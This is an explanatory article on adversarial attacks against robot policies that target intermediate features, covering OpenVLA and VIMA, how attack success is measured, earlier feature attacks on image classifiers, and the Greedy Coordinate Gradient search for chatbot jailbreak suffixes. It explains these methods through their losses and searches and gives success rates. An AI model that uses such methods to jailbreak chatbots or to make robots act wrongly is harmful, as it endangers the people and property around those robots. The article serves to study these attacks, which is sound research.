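# Adversarial attacks on robot policies that use the model's internal features

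## Robot policies, their internal features and how attacks are measured

A robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. An adversarial attack on such a policy is a deliberate change to its input that makes the robot act wrongly, such as a string of odd words in front of the instruction or a printed sticker on the table. Attackers usually find the change by optimisation. They pick a quantity that the network computes, measure how far a candidate input shifts it, and keep adjusting the input to shift it further. The most obvious quantity is the action the network outputs. Since 2024, researchers have also attacked robots by targeting the network's intermediate features, the vectors it computes between input and output. These attacks often cause more failures than attacks that target the action.

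Most of the policies in this research are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers make them by taking a vision-language model, which is already trained on images and text from the internet, and training it further on recordings of robots at work.

### From camera image to movement

OpenVLA, for example, is a seven-billion-parameter model that a group led from Stanford and Berkeley introduced in *OpenVLA* (2024), releasing its weights and training code. Suppose the model controls a robot arm over a toy kitchen and receives the instruction "put eggplant into pot" and one 224-by-224-pixel camera image.

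The image goes first to the vision encoder, which divides it into a grid of 256 cells. For each cell, the encoder computes a vector called a patch embedding, which summarises what is in and around that cell. (These patches are pieces of an ordinary image, not adversarial patches.) OpenVLA runs two encoders side by side and joins their vectors. SigLIP contributes information about what things are, and DINOv2 is better at capturing where they are. The joined vectors for all the cells make up the image embedding.

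A small network called the projector then converts each patch embedding into the format that the language model uses for words. Its outputs, the projected visual tokens, matter to an attacker because they are exactly the visual information that the language model receives, as *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the tokens no longer represent the eggplant, no later stage can recover it from the pixels.

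The language backbone, here Llama 2, takes the visual tokens and the words of the instruction as one sequence and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention recomputes the vector at every position as a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions, which lets information about the word "eggplant" combine with information about the purple object on the left. Each layer yields two more kinds of intermediate feature, the output of its attention step and the hidden state it passes to the next layer. Pang and colleagues hypothesise that the visual evidence tied to particular words in the instruction forms only in these middle layers and is not yet present at the projector's output.

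Finally, the action head converts the backbone's final hidden states into a movement. OpenVLA represents each movement as seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for opening or closing it. The arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card. An error in one cycle changes the scene for the next, which is one reason a small disturbance can cause the task to fail.

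Policies differ most in this last stage. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, distinguish three designs.

- **Discrete tokens.** OpenVLA splits the usual range of each of the seven numbers into 256 bins and treats every bin as a word in the language model's vocabulary. The model writes out an action as it would write a sentence, one token at a time, always choosing among fixed values. This is action discretisation. A disturbance that leaves the highest-scoring token in place leaves the movement exactly as it was.
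- **Continuous regression.** A small network reads the final hidden states and outputs real numbers directly. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant that *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes, replaces the language model's output layer with a four-layer network of this kind. It predicts eight movements at once, a so-called action chunk. With no bins to absorb them, small changes in the features pass through to the movement.
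- **Flow matching.** The policy starts from random noise in the shape of an action chunk and moves it, step by step, towards a usable one. At each step the network computes a direction from the image, the instruction and the robot's proprioception, its own measurement of its joint positions. The best-known policies of this type, π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, take ten such steps by default in the LIBERO experiments. The image thus affects the action ten times over instead of once.

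### Attacks, and who is in a position to mount them

An input that someone has altered to cause a wrong output is an adversarial example. Researchers first studied these with image classifiers, where the alteration is often a faint noise over the whole picture. Robots have two more practical entry points. An adversarial prefix is text placed before the instruction. An adversarial patch is a small optimised region of the image, corresponding in the physical world to a sticker that the camera can see. If $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the patch and $M$ a mask with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere, the attacked image is

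$$x_{\text{adv}} = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot \mathcal{T}(\delta),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\mathcal{T}$ imitates the distortions of a real camera view, such as a change of angle or distance. The attacker then looks for the patch that makes the policy's action on $x_{\text{adv}}$ differ most from its action on $x$.

An attacker who maximises this difference on average over many images and instructions gets a universal attack, a single patch or prefix that is prepared in advance and used unchanged on all of them. An untargeted attack tries to cause any failure, while a targeted attack tries to cause a particular behaviour. Targeted attacks are much harder because the robot has to do a specific wrong thing over many consecutive steps. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the existing methods and concluded that nearly all of them either make the task fail in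 some unspecified way or freeze the arm. To produce a chosen sequence of actions, the paper uses a backdoor, which requires the attacker to tamper with the training data.

An attacker's ability to optimise an attack depends on how much of the victim model they can read. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and all its internal computations, so they can calculate how each pixel affects any feature. With grey-box access, they can read only part of the model, typically the vision encoder. With black-box access, they can read none of it, so they have to learn from the robot's behaviour or optimise the attack on a surrogate, which is another model they can read and hope is similar to the victim.

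Only insiders have white-box access to a closed commercial system, but anyone with an internet connection can get it for many robot policies. OpenVLA's developers published their weights so that others could adapt them, and Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, attacked π0 and π0.5 using publicly released checkpoints (saved copies of the trained weights). The attacker needs the weights only while preparing the patch, and needs no further connection to the model once the patch is on the gripper. A laboratory or company that runs a downloaded checkpoint unchanged should assume that attackers have white-box access to it.

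An attacker who knows only that a robot uses a certain public model does not know how much of that model fine-tuning has left unchanged. Suppose a company trains a public checkpoint further on its own recordings and keeps the result private. If training left the vision encoder untouched, the attacker can still read that part exactly, and has grey-box access. This is enough for some methods. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that EDPA, a patch attack on image embeddings, needs only the encoder's parameters. If training changed the encoder, the public version is only a surrogate for it. Sources disagree about which case is usual. Li, Yin and colleagues write that developers typically freeze the visual encoder or adjust it only lightly, whereas OpenVLA's developers found that training it was crucial for good performance.

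Even when a policy is fully proprietary, an attacker may know which public vision-language model it was built from. Pang and colleagues study this situation and acknowledge that the risk is much lower if the developer keeps the identity of that model secret.

Papers use these labels differently. Yan and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who observes the policy's outputs, while Pang and colleagues use it for one who never interacts with the policy. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Intermediate Features in Adversarial Attacks*, use "gray-box" for optimising a prefix on one version of a robot model and testing it on a smaller version. Under the definitions above, this is a black-box attack with a very good surrogate.

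Besides being able to read the model, an attacker needs a way to get the altered input to the robot. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can hijack the user's command. Patch papers assume an attacker who can put an object in view of the camera, though most of their experiments paste the patch digitally into simulated camera images.

### Knowledge distillation

One of the central attacks in this literature is modelled on knowledge distillation, an ordinary training technique in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and accurate, and the student is small enough to run with little compute. Both receive the same input, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference between their outputs. The teacher's output contains more information than a label alone. If a classifier assigns 70% to "cat", 25% to "lynx"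 and almost nothing to "lorry", the student can also learn that "lynx" is closer to the right answer than "lorry".

Matching outputs alone leaves the student to work out by itself how to get there. FitNets, a method from 2014 that Zhao and colleagues cite as an inspiration, adds guidance in the middle of the network. Write $F_T(x)$ for a feature that the teacher computes at some intermediate layer and $F_S(x)$ for one of the student's. Training then also reduces

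$$\left\| r(F_S(x)) - F_T(x) \right\|^2,$$

where $r$ is a small adapter that converts the student's vector to the length of the teacher's. The student now gets a direct signal about its internal computations, and in practice its outputs tend to come closer to the teacher's as well.

Zhao and colleagues reversed this idea, reasoning that if pulling features together helps to pull outputs together, pushing features apart should help to drive outputs apart. They used the same distance between features but reversed its sign, and they optimised the input instead of the weights. The same model supplied both the clean and the attacked features. They call this adversarial distillation. The reasoning is plausible, but it is an analogy that distillation theory does not guarantee. Experiments are needed to show whether feature attacks work, because later layers may be insensitive to the direction in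 which an attacker has shifted a feature, and a large disturbance inside the network would then leave the robot's movement unchanged.

### VIMA-Bench and LIBERO

Nearly all of those experiments take place in simulation, on one of two benchmarks.

*VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced VIMA-Bench together with the VIMA policy. The benchmark has 17 kinds of tabletop task, each with thousands of variants that differ in their objects and textures. Instructions mix words with pictures, so "put this into that" may include images of a block and a bowl. Tests have four levels of difficulty. The easiest changes only where objects are placed. The second uses new combinations of familiar objects and textures, the third uses unfamiliar objects and textures, and the fourth uses tasks that were absent from training. Each trial is scored as either a success or a failure.

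VIMA is older than most VLA models and differs from the pipeline above in three ways. It detects the objects in an image and encodes each one separately, it builds on a pretrained language model rather than a vision-language model, and its actions are complete moves such as "pick and place". Like OpenVLA, it ends by converting a continuous internal vector into discrete values.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed their benchmark for a different purpose, to study whether a robot that learns tasks one after another retains the earlier ones. It contains 130 household manipulation tasks, and attack researchers mostly use four sets of ten:

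- Spatial: the robot must put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their location.
- Object: each task involves picking up and placing a different item.
- Goal: the objects and their layout stay the same, and only the aim changes.
- Long: tasks with a longer sequence of steps, also known as LIBERO-10.

The simulator counts a task as successful when every condition on a list holds, such as the bowl being on the plate and the drawer being open. A later variant, LIBERO-Plus, tests policies under ordinary disturbances. According to *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), it changes the camera position, the robot's state, the wording, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout. None of these changes is adversarial, but a policy can fail in an unfamiliar scene even without an attacker.

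### Counting failures

The basic measure on both benchmarks is the task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. Attack papers convert it into an attack success rate (ASR), and they do so in different ways. Take π0 on the Long tasks, where Tae and Lee measured 87% success without any attack, and suppose that some patch halves this to 43.5%. The raw ASR is the share of trials that fail under attack:

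$$100\% - 43.5\% = 56.5\%.$$

The relative ASR divides the loss by what the policy could do beforehand:

$$\frac{87\% - 43.5\%}{87\%} = 50\%.$$

The raw figure (56.5%) is higher than the relative one (50%) because it includes the 13% of trials in which the robot would have failed anyway. AttackVLA uses raw ASR for its untargeted attacks, as do Zhao and colleagues, while Tae and Lee use the relative form to avoid crediting an attack with those failures. *SABER* (2026) reports the difference between the two success rates, which would be 43.5 points here.

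The gap between raw and relative ASR is small for a policy that almost never fails and large for a weak one. With no patch in the image, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) lists a raw "ASR" of 14.5% for π0-FAST, a version of π0 with discrete action tokens, and 31% on the Long tasks.

Other definitions differ more. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) counts only episodes in which the policy normally succeeds and could also reach the attacker's goal if asked directly. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a "normalised" ASR that gives partial credit when the robot finishes late, so it is not a relative ASR despite the name. Relative ASR can be negative. One patch that Tae and Lee transferred between models scored −2.2% on the Long tasks, so the robot did slightly better with the patch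 than without it. With 100 trials per set of tasks, two more successes are enough to produce that score.

Even relative ASR does not show that the optimisation had any effect, because a patch or prefix can cause failures whatever its content. A patch covers part of the scene and may hide the object that the robot is supposed to grasp, while a prefix lengthens the instruction with text unlike anything in the training data. A fair test therefore also runs a random patch of the same size in the same place, or a random prefix, and measures how many more failures the optimised one causes. Pang and colleagues did this with patches covering 5% of the image. The table gives their success rates, averaged over the four LIBERO sets, and the ASR for random noise alone, calculated from those rates. UniVLA is another policy from the same ancestor as OpenVLA.

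| Policy | Success, no patch | Success, random patch | Raw ASR of random patch | Relative ASR of random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.75% | 48.98% | 51.0% | 28.8% |
| UniVLA | 93.08% | 67.55% | 32.5% | 27.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |

Meaningless noise reaches a raw attack success rate (ASR) of 51% on OpenVLA, so a paper that reported 55% with no comparison would show almost nothing about its attack. The same 55% on π0.5 would be a strong result. A plain grey square reduced OpenVLA's task success about as much as the noise did, which suggests that most of the drop comes from covering part of the view.

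The same is true of text attacks, and the baseline failure rate can vary widely between tasks in the same benchmark. On VIMA-Bench's Twist task, Zhao and colleagues recorded failure in 84.67% of trials with a random prefix and 85.56% with their optimised one. On Visual Manipulation, a simple task of putting an object into a container, the robot failed in under 1% of trials with the random prefix, so nearly every failure with the optimised prefix on that task is due to the attack.

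Random inputs can also help separate an attack's immediate effect from what happens after the attack ends. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed OpenVLA-OFT an EDPA patch, removed it after it had disturbed the robot's actions for about two seconds, and let the policy continue with a clean view. The policy then completed 36.2% of episodes on the Long tasks, compared with 95.7% after a random patch of the same size and position, so occlusion cannot explain the difference. In a stricter control, they disturbed the robot's actions by the same amount as the attack but in random directions, and the policy recovered in 89.9% of episodes. The optimised patch had therefore left the arm and the objects in positions from which the policy often could not finish the task, which happened much less often after random disturbances of the same size.

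## Feature attacks on image classifiers and language models before 2024

The first attacks on neural image classifiers tried to change the predicted label. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a final step, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. The attacker looked for a small change to the pixels that made a wrong class more probable than the right one, and ignored what the intermediate layers computed.

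### Making one image's features imitate another's

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at those layers instead. Their attack starts from two photographs, a source and a guide, for instance a car and a dog. It searches for an image that looks like the car but produces the dog's features inside the network:

$$\min_{I}\ \left\| \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g) \right\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \left\| I - I_s \right\|_\infty < \delta.$$

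Here $I_s$ is the source image, $I_g$ is the guide image, and $\phi_k(I)$ is the vector that the network computes at layer $k$ for image $I$. The limit $\delta$ on the change to each pixel is usually 10 out of 255 brightness levels, so a viewer sees an ordinary car with no trace of the dog.

The attack changed the label the network assigned, even though the attack's formula contains no class label. Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of source and guide images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and attacked a late layer of a standard network. The network gave the attacked image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label.

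The attack also changed the network's internal computations more than a label attack did. At the same late layer, the source and the attacked image shared 39% of their active units after a label attack and only 12% after a feature attack. The resulting features looked normal for the guide's class in several statistical tests, which makes such images hard to detect. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that this kind of attack gets past many defences designed to detect adversarial examples.

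On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images that Sabour and colleagues built on one network, usually without choosing the guide's label. The paper did not claim that this transfer between networks was unusually high. On a network trained further on a narrow set of pictures, the search at the late layer often stopped far from the guide's features, while an attack on the class scores worked easily. Sabour and colleagues suspected that the extra training had distorted the features, so that distance between them no longer meant much. Robot policies also get this kind of further training, so an attacker cannot assume that a good target feature in the original network is still a good target.

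### Removing the evidence of the original image

An untargeted attack does not need a guide image, because it only has to make the features stop representing what the image shows. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, built their Feature Disruptive Attack on this idea after examining how ordinary attacks affect features. They used feature inversion, which reconstructs a picture from a network's internal features, on an image altered by a standard output attack. The reconstruction looked remarkably like the clean photograph, so the features still described the original scene even though the network had changed its answer.

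Their attack divides the activations at each layer into two groups. Those that are above the local average on the clean image count as support for the current prediction, and the rest do not. The attacker then weakens the first group and strengthens the second at every layer:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \sum_i \Big[ \log \left\| l_i(\tilde{x})_{\text{low}} \right\|_2 - \log \left\| l_i(\tilde{x})_{\text{high}} \right\|_2 \Big].$$

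In this formula, $l_i(\tilde{x})$ is the output of layer $i$ on the attacked image, "high" selects the activations that were above average on the clean image, and "low" selects those that were below. A limit on pixel changes applies as before.

The new feature attack does not always change more labels than output attacks do. On the network ResNet-152, it changed 97.7% of labels, while a standard output attack changed 99.5%. But the feature attack moved the original label further down the network's ranking of 1,000 classes, to rank 380 on average, compared with 247 after the standard output attack. An output attack designed to push another class above the top class by a margin left the original label at rank 22.

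Whether an attack targets a classifier's features or its output matters when someone builds another system on the same features. Ganeshan and colleagues tested a captioning program whose developers had started from a public image classifier and trained it for two million further steps. They made their attacks using only the public classifier, which gave them grey-box access at best. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with descriptions written by people. Captions for clean images scored 103, and those for images from three output attacks scored between 47 and 49. Captions for images from the feature attack scored 4.9, close to the 2.8 for pure noise. They explain that an output attack may only shift the features towards a similar object, which still supports a reasonable caption, while their feature attack removes the evidence of the original object.

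Of the results from this period, the captioning test most resembles an attack on a modern robot policy, which is also built on a pretrained vision network. It shows that further training does not always protect a system, although Sabour and colleagues had trouble attacking a fine-tuned network. An important difference between the two tests is that Sabour and colleagues had to reach a particular point in feature space, while Ganeshan and colleagues only had to move away from one.

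### Why feature attacks transfer between models

Other researchers wanted adversarial images that would fool networks whose internals they could not access. A 2018 attack called TAP maximised the distance between clean and attacked features across all layers, together with an output loss. The objective of pushing the two sets of features apart therefore predates its use on robots.

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, concentrated on a single layer. Their method takes an adversarial image $x'$ that some other attack has produced and improves it. They first record how $x'$ shifts the features at layer $l$, which gives the direction $\Delta y' = F_l(x') - F_l(x)$. They then search for a new image $x''$ whose own shift, $\Delta y'' = F_l(x'') - F_l(x)$, goes as far as possible in that direction:

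$$\max_{x''}\ \Delta y'' \cdot \Delta y'.$$

The table shows the accuracy of four networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, when the attacker can read only ResNet18. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Both attacks ran for 20 steps in total.

| Network under attack | Output attack only | With Intermediate Level Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (the one the attacker reads) | 3.3% | 7.6% |
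| SENet18 | 44.4% | 27.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8% | 27.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% |

The attack became slightly weaker on ResNet18 and much stronger on the other three. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that output attacks overfit by exploiting peculiarities of the network they were computed on, which other networks do not share. The direction of the original shift is still useful, because it transfers far better than random noise. Pushing further in that direction in pixel space would make the change visible, but an attacker can do so in feature space because a large shift there need not require a large change to the pixels.

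How well the attack transfers to other networks depends on the layer it targets. In early layers, the direction from the output attack is a poor guide to what fools networks in general. The last layers are closely tied to how the source network separates its classes, so gains there do not transfer. For ResNet18, the best layer was the third of its four main blocks. Huang and colleagues also found a way to choose a nearly optimal layer by measuring feature shifts in the source network alone.

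Later work refined the method but kept its principle. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) cites evidence that larger disturbances in the middle layers generally transfer better. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the improved image inevitably drifts from the direction fixed in the first stage, and merged the two stages. All these experiments transferred images between classifiers that do the same job, so they do not show that a disturbance would transfer between robots with different bodies and actions.

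### When the output gives the attacker a weak signal

Even an attacker who can read every weight may have trouble optimising an output loss. Optimisation depends on the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly, and softmax can make this gradient almost vanish when the network is very confident. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that the derivative of a class's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$.

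Defensive distillation, a variant of knowledge distillation, was a defence that made networks extremely confident. Developers divided the logits by a large number, such as 100, only during training, so the network learned to produce logits about 100 times larger. This reduced the success rate of one established attack on handwritten digits to 0.45%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by 100 again when computing the gradient, adjusted the rule for choosing pixels, and succeeded on 96.4% of images.

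In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences published at one leading conference that year relied on obfuscated gradients. These are gradients that a defence's design has made useless to an attacker, although adversarial inputs still exist. They may be missing or wrong because a step in the computation is not smooth, vary at random between runs, or shrink or explode over a very long computation. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the other in part.

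One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. Combined with training on attacked images, the defence appeared to keep 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding for the forward pass but substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than the same kind of training achieves without the encoding. Adversarial images built on a different network had already reduced accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign because an attacker who can read the whole model should do at least as well as one who cannot.

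OpenVLA's action bins create a similar obstacle, although they are not a defence. A loss on an earlier feature avoids this obstacle. The repeated steps of a flow-matching policy may instead cause the problem of long computations.

An attacker can also keep an output loss and fix its gradient, as Carlini and Wagner did, instead of switching to a feature loss. On OpenVLA, the attacker can optimise the scores of the action bins before the model picks one. When a feature attack on a robot beats an output attack, part of the difference may be due to a badly designed output attack.

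### Searching over words with gradients

For years, automatic attacks on language models were unreliable because attackers couldn't change a word such as "put" by a tiny amount, the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search that worked much better than earlier ones. The attack tries to make a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse by adding a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) after the request. Its loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing.

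The attacker can represent each token as a vector with one entry for every token in the model's fixed vocabulary, where the chosen token's entry is one and the rest are zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to this vector gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if each vocabulary token took the current token's place. The attacker uses these estimates to shortlist promising swaps at each position. Because the estimates are often wrong, the attacker then tries a random sample of the shortlisted swaps on the model, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process.

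Most of the search method used by Zou and colleagues came from two earlier methods, HotFlip and AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and considers swaps only there, while the new search considers all positions at every step. This change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% at making the open model Vicuna produce an exact harmful phrase. To find a universal string, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over many requests and several models. Such strings worked on up to 84% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights the attackers could not read, but on only 2.1% of requests to Anthropic's Claude.

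Zou and colleagues used a loss on the model's output, but their search can use any loss that depends smoothly on the token vectors, such as the distance between two intermediate features. Researchers who later attacked robots through their instructions could therefore keep the search and replace the loss.

### The iCub humanoid

*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) was an early study of these attacks on robot vision. It examined the iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects when a person shows them to it. Retraining a deep network on the robot would take too much computing power, so the iCub uses a fixed network, pretrained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 4,096 features. A small classifier then names the object from these features, and the robot updates only this classifier when its teacher corrects it.

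The attack compares class scores. If $f_k$ is the score of the correct object, the attacker minimises

$$f_k(x) - \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x),$$

which pushes the best wrong answer above the right one. The gradient passes through the 4,096 features on its way to the pixels, but the objective does not mention them. Melis and colleagues tested it on recorded images of 28 household objects and could, for example, make a bottle of detergent register as a cup. In one case they changed only the pixels of the bottle's label, to imitate a sticker, though they did not print one. They measured recognition and did not test what the robot would do after a mistake.

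Melis and colleagues examined the features afterwards to find out why the attack worked. Random noise of a fixed size moved an image's features by 0.022 on average, while an adversarial change of the same size moved them by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far. They also let the classifier reject images whose features were unlike anything in its training data. This forced attackers to make larger changes, but large enough changes moved the features in among those of a different object, which no classifier that uses only the features can detect. They concluded that a full solution would have to make the feature network itself more stable.

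By 2017 there was evidence that the weakness in a robot's vision lay in its features, but Melis and colleagues used the features to diagnose the weakness and did not target them in an attack. The iCub robot would have suited a grey-box attack, since anyone with a copy of its pretrained network could have tried to disturb the features without access to the classifier.

The reasons robot researchers made so little use of feature attacks before 2024 are partly guesswork. On the iCub, an attacker with full access had little to gain from them, because the class scores were only one simple step away from the features and gave a usable gradient. The robot's vision system also produced a label, so a wrong label was the obvious measure of success. A policy like VIMA produces no such label between the image and the movement, and it computes its action through many more layers and a final discretisation.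 It also takes instructions in words, and attackers had no reliable automatic way to search for adversarial text until Zou and colleagues published one in July 2023.

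## The 2024 adversarial distillation attack on VIMA

In November 2024, Zhao and colleagues at Wuhan University attacked VIMA using a search method that Zou and colleagues had published sixteen months earlier. They searched for a short nonsense prefix that makes the robot act wrongly when an attacker adds it to an instruction. In one example, the user asks the robot to put a yellow square in a bowl, but with the prefix added, the arm picks up a red object.

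Other researchers had already made VIMA fail by changing its instructions. Earlier in 2024, Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, reworded the instructions for four tasks. They swapped adjectives and nouns for synonyms, for instance, or used more words to say the same thing. Performance fell by 19.4% on average. They kept each instruction close to the original so that a basic filter could not easily catch the change, and they chose the words without using the model's internal computations. Zhao and colleagues used those computations to guide an automatic search, and their wording no longer resembled normal language.

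### From instruction to action in VIMA

An instruction $p$ for VIMA is a sequence of words and pictures. A pretrained language-model encoder called T5 turns it into a row of vectors, $E(p)$. Zhao and colleagues divide the rest of the policy into two parts. The controller decoder $D_c$ combines these vectors with the history $h$, which records what the robot has seen and done so far, and computes one vector for the next action. The action decoder $D_a$ converts that vector into a movement:

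$$\pi(p,h) = D_a\big(D_c(E(p),h)\big).$$

The controller of the largest VIMA model, which has 200 million parameters, consists of 11 blocks. According to Jiang and colleagues, each block first applies cross-attention, in which every history vector collects a weighted mix of the prompt vectors:

$$H' = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_H K_P^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_P.$$

The queries $Q_H$ come from the history, the keys $K_P$ and values $V_P$ come from the prompt, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax makes the weights for each history vector add up to one, so any weight on the extra prompt vectors from an adversarial prefix leaves less for the real instruction. The prefix also affects the instruction earlier, because T5 mixes information between all parts of the prompt before the prompt reaches the controller. After cross-attention, each block applies self-attention, which mixes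 information between the history vectors.

The action decoder turns the controller's last vector into an action consisting of two poses, such as where to pick an object up and where to put it down. For each pose, six small networks called action heads each choose one bin from a fixed set. Two set the position on the table and four set the rotation. Jiang and colleagues use 50 bins along one axis of the table and 100 along the other. The table measures 0.5 by 1 metre, so each bin is about a centimetre wide if the bins cover it evenly. A disturbance that changes one of the twelve choices may be harmless, since an object meant for a bowl usually still lands in it when placed a centimetre off target.

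### The three losses

Zhao and colleagues write $p_a \oplus p$ for the instruction $p$ with the adversarial prefix $p_a$ in front of it. They compare three losses, each with a minus sign so that minimising it increases the difference.

The most obvious loss compares the robot's output with the correct action $a^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{discrete}} = -\left\| \pi(p_a \oplus p, h) - a^* \right\|^2.$$

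Zhao and colleagues argue that this works badly on a robot because the output can take only certain values, so a small change to the prompt often leaves it where it was. Their alternative is to measure the difference one stage earlier, in the continuous vector that the controller passes to the action decoder. If this vector is $c$ for the clean instruction and $c_a$ for the instruction with the prefix, the loss is

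$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{continuous}} = -\left\| c_a - c \right\|^2.$$

They chose this vector because it is the last one before the bins and therefore the most closely tied to the movement. The third loss goes further back and compares the outputs of all the self-attention layers, $f$ for the clean instruction and $f_a$ for the attacked one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-attn}} = -\left\| f_a - f \right\|^2.$$

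The full attack minimises a weighted sum of the continuous and self-attention losses. Although the formulas use squared distance, the experiments used cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The attack finds the prefix with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the token search by Zou and colleagues, using this weighted sum as the loss.

Zhao and colleagues call the self-attention loss adversarial distillation because it pushes features apart, whereas ordinary distillation pulls them together. The clean instruction supplies the reference features, as a teacher normally would. A student usually learns to match both the teacher's final output and its intermediate features. Similarly, the attack's other loss pushes apart the vector nearest the output, while the self-attention loss pushes apart the features in the middle.

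*LAMP* (2026), an attack that adds noise to the inputs of multi-image models, uses a similar objective. It minimizes the cosine similarity between clean and attacked hidden states, averaged over all decoder layers, alongside a loss on the model's answers.

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for choosing self-attention. A small change to one element can alter the attention weights for the whole sequence, and the effect can grow from layer to layer. Self-attention also combines information from the entire input, so disturbing it may disturb the model's overall representation of the scene and the instruction. These reasons fit VIMA's controller only loosely, because its self-attention layers work on the history, which does not include the prefix. The prefix can reach those layers only through cross-attention, which seems the more direct target.

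### Other meanings of "distillation"

Research on adversarial attacks uses the word "distillation" for several procedures with different aims, and even "adversarial distillation" can mean something else.

Some developers make a small student model more resistant to attacks by showing it adversarial inputs and training it to match the answers of a large teacher model that already handles such inputs well. Researchers often call this adversarial distillation or robust distillation. It changes the student's weights, brings the two models' answers closer together and makes attacks harder, so it is nearly the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues do.

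An attacker can also use ordinary distillation to copy a model whose weights are secret. They send the model many inputs, record its outputs and train their own network to reproduce them. They can then read every weight of the copy and use it as a surrogate to prepare an attack on the original. Zhao and colleagues don't need this step because they assume white-box access to VIMA.

Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, is a further sense of the word.

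### Thirteen tasks and one training example

The main experiment used the 200-million-parameter VIMA model and 13 of the 17 tasks in VIMA-Bench. The tasks were set at the easiest level, where the training data contained every instruction word for word. Zhao and colleagues point out that VIMA is more accurate at this level than at the harder ones, which should make it more difficult to attack.

They optimised the prefix on a single demonstration of Visual Manipulation, the task of putting an object into a container, then used it unchanged on all 13 tasks. They tested each task on 150 demonstrations and repeated the experiment with three random seeds, giving 450 trials per result. These trials are not fully independent, because each method produced at most three different prefixes.

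The main comparison used prefixes of 25 tokens and four baselines:

- a random prefix;
- Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) with a loss on the model's output;
- momentum GCG, which also takes into account the gradient from the previous step;
- gradient descent, which adjusts the token vectors freely and at the end replaces each with the most similar real token.

On average, the robot failed in 20.79% of trials with a random prefix, 35.26% with GCG, 39.59% with momentum GCG and 47.08% with the new attack. With gradient descent, it failed in only 18.96%, less than with the random prefix. Zhao and colleagues suggest that gradient descent's last step, converting back to real tokens, undoes its earlier progress.

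These are raw attack success rates, so they include tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often it fails with no prefix. Jiang and colleagues report this for the same model size and the same 13 tasks, and the table includes their figures as a rough guide. The two sets of figures come from separate runs and do not match perfectly. On Pick in Order then Restore, for example, Jiang and colleagues recorded more failures without a prefix than Zhao and colleagues did with a random one.

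| Task | No prefix (Jiang and colleagues) | Random prefix | GCG | Momentum GCG | New attack | New attack minus random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Shape | 3.0% | 7.78% | 77.33% | 88.89% | 98.44% | +90.66 |
| Visual Manipulation | 0.0% | 0.67% | 32.44% | 53.78% | 81.78% | +81.11 |
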